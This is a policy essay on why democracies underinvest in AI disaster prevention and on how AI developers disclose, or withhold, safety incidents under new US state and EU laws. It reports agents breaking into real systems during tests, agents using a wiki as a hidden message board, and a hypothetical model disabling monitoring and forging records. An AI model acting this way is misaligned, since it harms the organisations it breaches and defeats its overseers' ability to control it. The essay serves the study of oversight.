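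Disasters don't always help incumbents. Gasper and Reeves (*Make it Rain*, 2011) found that voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but react more strongly to what those officials do in response. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that coverage of the bungled early response hurt the party more than the relief money helped it, although the Iraq war was also unpopular by then.

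### Do voters not care, or not know?

Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not tell whether voters were indifferent to preparedness or had never heard of it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think lack of information is the better explanation. In their large national surveys, most respondents wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. They preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Supporters of prevention also brought it up in their own words before the researchers mentioned it, so they were probably not just giving the answer that sounded responsible.

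These results conflict with the election results less than they seem to. Researchers tell survey respondents what a hypothetical candidate did about prevention, but voters in a real election have to find out for themselves, and the news rarely covers a levee that holds. Politicians may make this worse. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention, a belief that gives legislators little reason to publicize preventive work such as levees.

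Gilens and colleagues also collected ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that they passed as often as other measures. This is stronger evidence than a survey because voters were committing real money. But a ballot measure brings the project to every voter's attention, which an ordinary election does not.

If they are right, c can be negative, because prevention that voters know about may win votes even if no disaster comes. Healy and Malhotra also found a hint of this. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Democrats held the White House, and between 1996 and 2000 the change in their vote share was 1.9 points better in the participating counties than elsewhere, though something else about those counties may explain the difference. The Bush administration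 canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program reportedly helped limit the damage from that earthquake.

Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the survey, tells officials that they are wrong to expect punishment for spending on prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he attaches three conditions: the spending must not be wasteful, the project must be bipartisan, and officials must explain what losses and suffering it would avoid. AI bills can meet the second condition, as the Democrats Lieu and Trahan have Republican co-sponsors, Moran and Obernolte.

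Voters may have good reasons to distrust a politician who asks for money to prevent a disaster. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates. A voter might reasonably suspect that an AI licensing rule exists to protect the largest developers from smaller competitors, and the suspicion would be hard to check.

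### When few voters are watching

If voters don't notice prevention, other people have more influence over it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He argues that business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore. Politicians gain nothing by mastering these issues, so they defer to managers, who already understand them. Journalists defer to managers too, and informal committees full of industry experts write many of the rules. When the public starts to pay attention, business loses much of this advantage, because politicians can win votes by opposing it.

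AI in general drew wide public attention in 2026, but the details of safety testing mostly did not. Very few voters have a view on which evaluations a model should pass. If Culpepper is right, developers have the most influence over these details.

Public attention also fades. The economist Downs set out what he called the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*.

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
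2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. They learn what a fix would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. They become discouraged or bored, or prefer not to think about it.
5. Another issue takes over, although the agencies and programs from the period of alarm usually survive.

Public interest in flood protection faded quickly in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In figures collected by Healy and Malhotra, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 placed repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters named flood protection as their top concern, though the questions differed, which exaggerates the drop. Programs can continue after interest fades but fall behind schedule. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the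 city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck. The SAFE AI Act delays most of its measures by 18 months, about the time it took for public interest in flood protection to fade in New Orleans.

Even a lasting concern may not affect an election, because each vote covers many issues at once. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate analyze this in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008). For example, suppose that 70 percent of voters want mandatory safety tests for AI, but 95 percent choose their candidate on other grounds, such as the cost of living. The other 5 percent vote on AI alone, and four in five of them oppose the tests, perhaps because they work in the industry. A candidate who supports the tests then gains the votes of 1 percent of the electorate and loses those of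 4 percent. Both candidates therefore oppose the tests, even though most voters want them. Donors who care about one issue can have the same effect.

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue separately from the rest. If the same electorate voted on the tests alone, they would pass with 70 percent. California's Proposition 1E, a 2006 measure to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, won 64 percent of the vote. It won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. Timing also mattered. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but Healy and Malhotra point out that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina. The ballot measures of November 2026 let people vote separately on data centers but not on dangerous models.

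### Before and after an AI accident

Each of these theories predicts how democracies will treat AI safety before and after an accident that the public can see.

| Theory | Before a visible accident | After one |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention condition | Incumbents do little unless they think an accident is likely within their term | They raise their estimates of p and L, and act mostly against a repeat |
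| Quiet politics | Developers have great influence over testing rules | Developers lose influence until attention moves on |
| Issue-attention cycle | Experts worry and most voters don't | Lawmakers act quickly, the public tires of the costs, and some new agencies survive |
| Issue bundling | Candidates follow the few voters and donors who decide on AI alone | More people vote on AI, so candidates move toward the majority |

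Culpepper's and Downs's theories make similar predictions until public attention fades. After that, Culpepper's theory implies that developers regain their influence, while Downs expected new institutions to last. Both could happen, because an agency that Congress created in a panic might survive for decades and gradually come to depend on developers for its expertise. A law passed soon after an accident is therefore more useful if it gives the agency its own staff and a budget that Congress doesn't have to renew each year.

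Politicians are also likely to guard against the kind of disaster that has just happened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invested heavily in protecting passenger jets, perhaps too heavily in Healy and Malhotra's view, while spending on preparing for natural disasters fell. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, Congress might well regulate agents strictly but do nothing about models that help people make biological weapons.

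All of this assumes that an election follows the accident. After the Elbe flood, nearly everyone in Germany could still vote, and Schröder could pay for new houses. There may be no election or recovery after the worst AI accidents, in which most people die or humans permanently lose control of the systems. Without a later election, politicians have no votes to lose, so L is zero, and so is p × L × a, however likely the disaster is.

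Elections therefore give politicians a reason to prevent accidents only if the electorate would survive them. They still help prevent the worst accidents when the same safeguards work against both kinds. For example, controls that stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test today might also help contain a much more capable agent, but a filter that blocks fraudulent emails would not.

Other differences between AI accidents and floods make prevention more likely. The chance of a severe flood changes slowly, but the chance of a serious AI accident could rise from 2 percent to 10 percent between one term and the next as models improve. The incumbent in the example would then act without waiting for an accident. Testing rules also cost taxpayers little, since developers pay for most of the tests. But a developer that dislikes the rules can spend money to oppose the politician who wrote them.

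Other differences between floods and AI make politicians less likely to try to prevent an AI disaster. Hydrologists can estimate the probability of a flood from centuries of records. No comparable record exists for AI, so a politician who would rather not act can always find an expert with a low estimate. She can also blame the developer after a disaster, which reduces her losses unless voters can learn what she knew about the danger and when.

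## What do AI developers keep secret, and on what grounds?

Developers are often the first to know about an AI danger, and voters can't find out what a politician knew about it unless somebody told the politician. Developers have good reasons to keep many of their methods secret, but those reasons rarely justify hiding that something dangerous has happened. Yet in 2026, OpenAI and Google each kept quiet for weeks about break-ins by their own models.

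### What outsiders cannot see

Developers have models they never sell. According to OpenAI (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face in July involved an "internal-only research prototype" that the company never meant to release. Legislators who don't know what such models can do may write a law that leaves them out, as the Lieu–Moran bill would.

Developers publish many test scores, but often without the detail another team would need to repeat the tests. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, voters could not tell how far the model fell short of the company's standard, or whether that standard was high enough.

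Developers reveal even less about the data, amount of computing and techniques they use in training. Without cost figures, legislators can't tell which models would exceed the Lieu–Moran bill's $100 million threshold. They also can't tell whether a model did well on a safety test because it is safe or because its training data included the test.

If voters judge officials by results, they most need to hear about safety incidents. In October OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A voter who had heard only about the incident involving Hugging Face would have thought such incidents far rarer than they were.

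Outsiders also can't see how much a developer's staff disagree. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed sources who say his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill. But the senators had no good way to find out whether most of his colleagues agreed with him.

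### Measuring disclosure

The most systematic measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering what goes into a flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies sent reports on their own practices when asked, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies could respond to their scores before publication.

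The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. OpenAI's score had fallen 14 points since 2024, and Meta's had fallen 29.

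The fall in scores since 2024 probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies have become. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI and DeepSeek. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new procedure that prompted companies to publish previously unpublished information. Still, some companies became more secretive about the same information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

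The index also measures secrecy about danger only loosely, because many of its indicators concern matters such as data licensing and energy use. The researchers scored each company on one flagship product, so the scores give little information about internal prototypes or break-ins. Newer models have since overtaken OpenAI's o3, one of the products scored. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model.

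### Law, contracts and silence

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who steals or leaks it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A training technique easily qualifies as a trade secret. The law encourages companies to mark documents confidential by default, because they lose protection for whatever they share freely. But it leaves owners free to publish their own secrets, so a company that cites trade secrets is choosing to withhold the information.

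Companies also use contracts to limit what employees can say. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing what they learned at work, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if they rely only on public facts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and forbidden them to mention that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and the company released former employees from the agreement. Non-disparagement terms like these don't protect technology, because a competitor learns nothing useful from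 a former employee's opinion that OpenAI is careless.

Outside testers see more than the public does, but the developer sets the limits. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly a week of events and gave them only a few days in its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers did get about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which METR called an "excellent precedent". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups want to stay on good terms with a developer because it can end their access. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according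 to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

Giving test results to the government doesn't make them public either. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it exempts classified information and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that business information is exempt if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on a promise of privacy. The company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Results that a developer gives CAISI under a voluntary agreement could easily qualify. The exemption applies less clearly to rules that the government wrote itself, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the White House's unpublished testing framework.

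Developers often need no legal protection to keep something secret, because nothing requires them to disclose it. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, but the employees' claim was about executives. It did not say when it had found out. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer.

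### Four break-ins and their dates

In each of these 2026 incidents a model got into real computer systems during training or testing. The dates are American ones.

| Incident | Date of the event | Developer knew | Public learned | Delay after the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal in Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | At least 42 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's role | 1 day |
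| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | By 24 July | 30 July | About 6 days |
| Three companies (Google) | May | End of July | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

Much of the delay between event and publication came from developers not knowing about the incidents, rather than from secrecy. OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic found its earliest case about three months after it happened. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and told the affected organizations on 27 July.

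The victims often didn't notice either. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organizations at first, and neither had detected anything, according to The State of AI. When a victim notices nothing, the public depends entirely on the developer to disclose the attack. Hugging Face, however, caught the intruder itself and announced the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made its fastest disclosure in this case, which would have been the hardest for it to hide.

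That announcement also led to the discovery of other cases. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went back through its old training and testing runs and found the Medicare breach. OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 test runs, and it found its three incidents. Even without the announcement, OpenAI might have caught its own agents, since an internal alarm went off on 19 July, but Anthropic would have had less reason to look.

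In late July, the security company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached real systems during tests it had run, as Constantin reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Of the four, Google took the longest to tell the public after learning of a breach. It informed federal authorities and the three companies breached by its Gemini model. It told the public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*.

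These four cases can't show how long disclosure usually takes, because a developer that never told anyone would not be in the table.

### From the Medicare portal to a hearing in Sydney

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and took non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

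Australians know unusually well what happened next because the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

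Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, US time, and said he had spoken to Altman to express "extreme concern", as Zimmermann reported in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (2026). The announcement came about six weeks after OpenAI recorded the incident, and the Australian government was responsible for two weeks of that delay. Some of that time went into checking and repairing the portal, but the messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

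OpenAI apologized to Australians in a blog post the following week. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee on AI. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon opened with another apology: "We should have handled our responsibilities better" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

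The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also agreed that without OpenAI's email, Services Australia might never have discovered the breach.

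Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with incomplete information, and would review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said the company had, the week before, told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If OpenAI's account is accurate, public pressure had already changed how the company behaved. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic's record in July supports him, since it took three days after identifying the incidents to notify the organizations it could reach.

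The hearing was mainly about the company's conduct. The fuller account of the government's own delay came on 23 November, when a minister released the emails and texts at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Labor, the governing party, now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Which reasons hold up

Competition is a good reason to keep training methods secret. A rival that learned them could copy a model without paying for the research, and might be less careful. News of a break-in doesn't reveal those methods. The developer may lose customers over it, but a company has no fair claim to customers who would leave if they knew the truth. Competitors do benefit from hearing that a new approach works, because they then know where to invest. A developer can be vague about how it built the model to protect such information, and still report what the model did.

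Security justifies hiding the defenses around a model and any weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Security researchers commonly tell the owner of a flawed system first and publish later. Google's Project Zero team normally gives owners 90 days to fix a flaw. The public can reasonably wait that long, but the owner can't fix a flaw without knowing about it. While OpenAI stayed silent for 29 days, the Medicare portal remained open to anyone else who found the same weakness, so security was a reason to report it sooner.

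Personal privacy is a reason to remove names and users' conversations from what a company publishes. Anthropic did not name the organizations whose systems its models entered. This omission matters little to voters but more to journalists, who can't check Anthropic's account with the victims. Privacy can also be a reason to disclose, because people whose records a model has read may need to protect themselves.

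Developers are justified in keeping methods secret when publishing them would help attackers. They may even be justified in briefly not disclosing that a danger exists, because while a way around a model's safeguards still works, news of it may send people looking for it. This reason no longer applies once the developer fixes the problem, and it is never a reason not to tell a regulator in confidence.

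In the 2026 incidents, however, the companies mostly gave other reasons in public. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted more facts, which might excuse a delay of a few days. Google said that disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped once it recognized real companies. It compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its systems and pays them for it, but nobody had invited Gemini. It is reassuring that Gemini stopped, but voters might also want to know that it got into the companies' systems. Google was also judging its own conduct when it said that disclosure was unnecessary.

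After the wiki incident, OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behavior. That is true, but Anthropic published within a week without one. Anthropic also got headlines about Claude hacking three organizations, while Google avoided similar headlines for seven more weeks. A developer that expects its rivals to stay quiet has a commercial reason to do the same. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. OpenAI has something to gain from such a rule because it would also bind Google.

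## What makes safety information public?

California and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Under all four sets of rules, the reports go to officials, who do not have to publish them. Voters therefore still learn about particular incidents mostly from companies, insiders and journalists.

### Four sets of rules

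The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months they also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California officials may therefore know something about unreleased models that voters don't.

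The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar to California's law because late negotiations replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, also allows 72 hours and adds a yearly audit.

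In Europe, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the details. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it still has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

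| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Same | Same | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
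| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What they may redact from published documents | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, including from the audit report | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
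| What the public sees | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and yearly anonymized incident data from 2027 | Same, with incident data from 2028 | Same, with frameworks and a redacted yearly audit from 2028 and incident data from 2029 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

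For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, the European maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's. The state penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

### What counts as an incident

All three states use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident.

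- Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
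- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Most of the break-ins of 2026 probably fit none of these definitions. Nobody died when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki come closer to the fourth definition, but OpenAI would still have had to conclude both that they had deceived it and that catastrophe had become materially more likely. State legislators wrote these definitions for disasters, but voters and officials would learn more from the smaller failures that come before a disaster.

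The European Commission's code is broader. Under it, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the code applied to an agent operating in Australia, OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company first wrote to the Australian government. Under the code, developers should also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and social media, which matters because they missed several of the 2026 break-ins when they happened.

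None of these rules requires a developer to tell the victim. If a company's model broke into a hospital's system, the company could report the break-in to California or EU authorities on time without telling the hospital, unless a separate data-breach law applied.

### One incident under SB 53

Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 March 2028 that a model writing code for the company's engineers has switched off a monitoring tool and forged the records to hide it. Nobody is hurt. SB 53 then works as follows.

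1. The company decides whether this is a critical safety incident. Only the fourth definition could apply. If the company concludes that the risk of catastrophe has not materially increased, it reports nothing and the process ends there.
2. If the incident qualifies, the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use.
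3. The office reviews the report. It may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security.
4. A journalist asks for the report under the California Public Records Act. The office can refuse, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from that act.
5. Americans vote on 7 November 2028.
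6. The office's yearly report is due on 1 January 2029. It goes to the legislature and the governor, and it combines incidents and leaves out names.

If the yearly report reaches the public, a voter might learn from it that a model had deceived its developer sometime in the past year. The voter would learn this ten months after the discovery and eight weeks after the election.

If the company also released the model in the summer, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, though SB 53 doesn't require it to mention the incident. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that boasted about its monitoring could be in legal trouble.

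The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response. But the exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the developer has fixed the problem. New York could avoid this without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider rules requiring developers to publish information after an incident.

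A better argument for confidentiality is that people report more when reporting doesn't hurt them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. But NASA puts the reports, without names, in a database that anyone can search, and a separate agency publishes full investigations of accidents that name the airline. Under SB 53, a report of a catastrophe that kills 50 people is as confidential as a report of a near miss.

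### Auditors

The California and New York laws rely on the developer's own account. New York legislators considered requiring outside auditors but dropped the idea before passing the bill, according to MultiState. Illinois kept the audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this change as a move from transparency to verification. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

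From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

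The audit has two weaknesses. It covers only whether the developer has followed the disclosure rules and its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework can still pass. The Illinois General Assembly also entitled state officials to only the redacted report. If the developer redacts an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, the attorney general can't see it either. She can read the developer's justification for the redaction but can't check it against the original text.

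The developer also chooses its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants then polluted less. Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

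On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI said it would support the measure.

### Insiders who speak

An employee can reveal what a company left out of its published documents. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the employee who made a report each month what they have done about it.

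The protection is narrow, however.

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is mainly about violations of law.
- The danger must be specific, substantial and catastrophic, unless the company has broken SB 53 itself. An engineer who sees a model break into one company's network might not qualify.
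- It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public.

Illinois copied most of this, but RAISE has no whistleblower section. European law goes further in one respect, because the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public after officials have failed to act, or when the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. The AI Act extends the directive to cover breaches of its own rules.

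When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote on X on 8 September 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views within days. SB 53 probably didn't cover Coxon, because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and it wouldn't have protected a post on X even if it had covered him.

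The News International credits the post with bringing three senators together on one bill, much as LaCasse's unnamed sources did. The dates suggest a smaller effect. The day after the post, Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on legislation with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", as The Korea Times reports. If everyone meant the same bill, Coxon may have sped it up but didn't start it. He can't have caused California's auditing law either, since the legislature had to pass it before Newsom could sign it.

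Coxon broadened the debate. The Korea Times found that lawmakers who rarely speak forcefully about AI had joined in, which they had not done after earlier warnings from staff at the same companies.

Critics objected that Coxon had revealed nothing. *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary from the newsletter amuse on X, points out that he produced no memo and no hidden incident, and that he answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners. This is a fair description of his evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but his post did bring out information about what the staff believe. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 percent,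 while calling the risk from current models relatively low. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority inside AI companies, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

Two colleagues can't show what most employees think, though. In 2026, employees also signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatures on a letter show that at least that many insiders are willing to back a view, which a single resignation can't show. But the public can't tell whether the colleagues who didn't sign disagreed or were afraid for their jobs. In 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public, six of them withheld their names. Anonymous staff surveys would be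 more informative. The European Commission's code mentions such surveys as one sign of a healthy safety culture, but it doesn't ask companies to publish the results.

### Journalists

Journalists have revealed much of the safety information that the disclosure laws do not make public, including the wiki incident and Gemini's break-ins. In the wiki case, reporters relied on employees whom SB 53 did not protect for talking to the press, so the next such story depends on someone taking the same risk.

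Press coverage also affects whether information changes votes. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery had spent federal money and publishing the results. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared towns audited before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt towns audited afterward. When auditors had found two cases of corruption, publishing them before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station.

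This is about the best result an advocate of disclosure could hope for, but disclosure doesn't always produce it. Dunning and colleagues (2019) pooled coordinated experiments from five countries, in which researchers gave voters information about their politicians' performance, and found no overall effect on how people voted. One plausible reason is that most voters in those experiments got the information privately, while in Brazil radio stations broadcast it to everyone at once and opponents could campaign on it. The yearly report under SB 53 is a poor subject for radio or a campaign because it doesn't name anyone.

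### Does disclosure change what companies do?

There is little research specifically on AI incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and claims to be the first systematic study of how the United States might design such a system. Evidence on whether disclosure works has to come from older disclosure rules.

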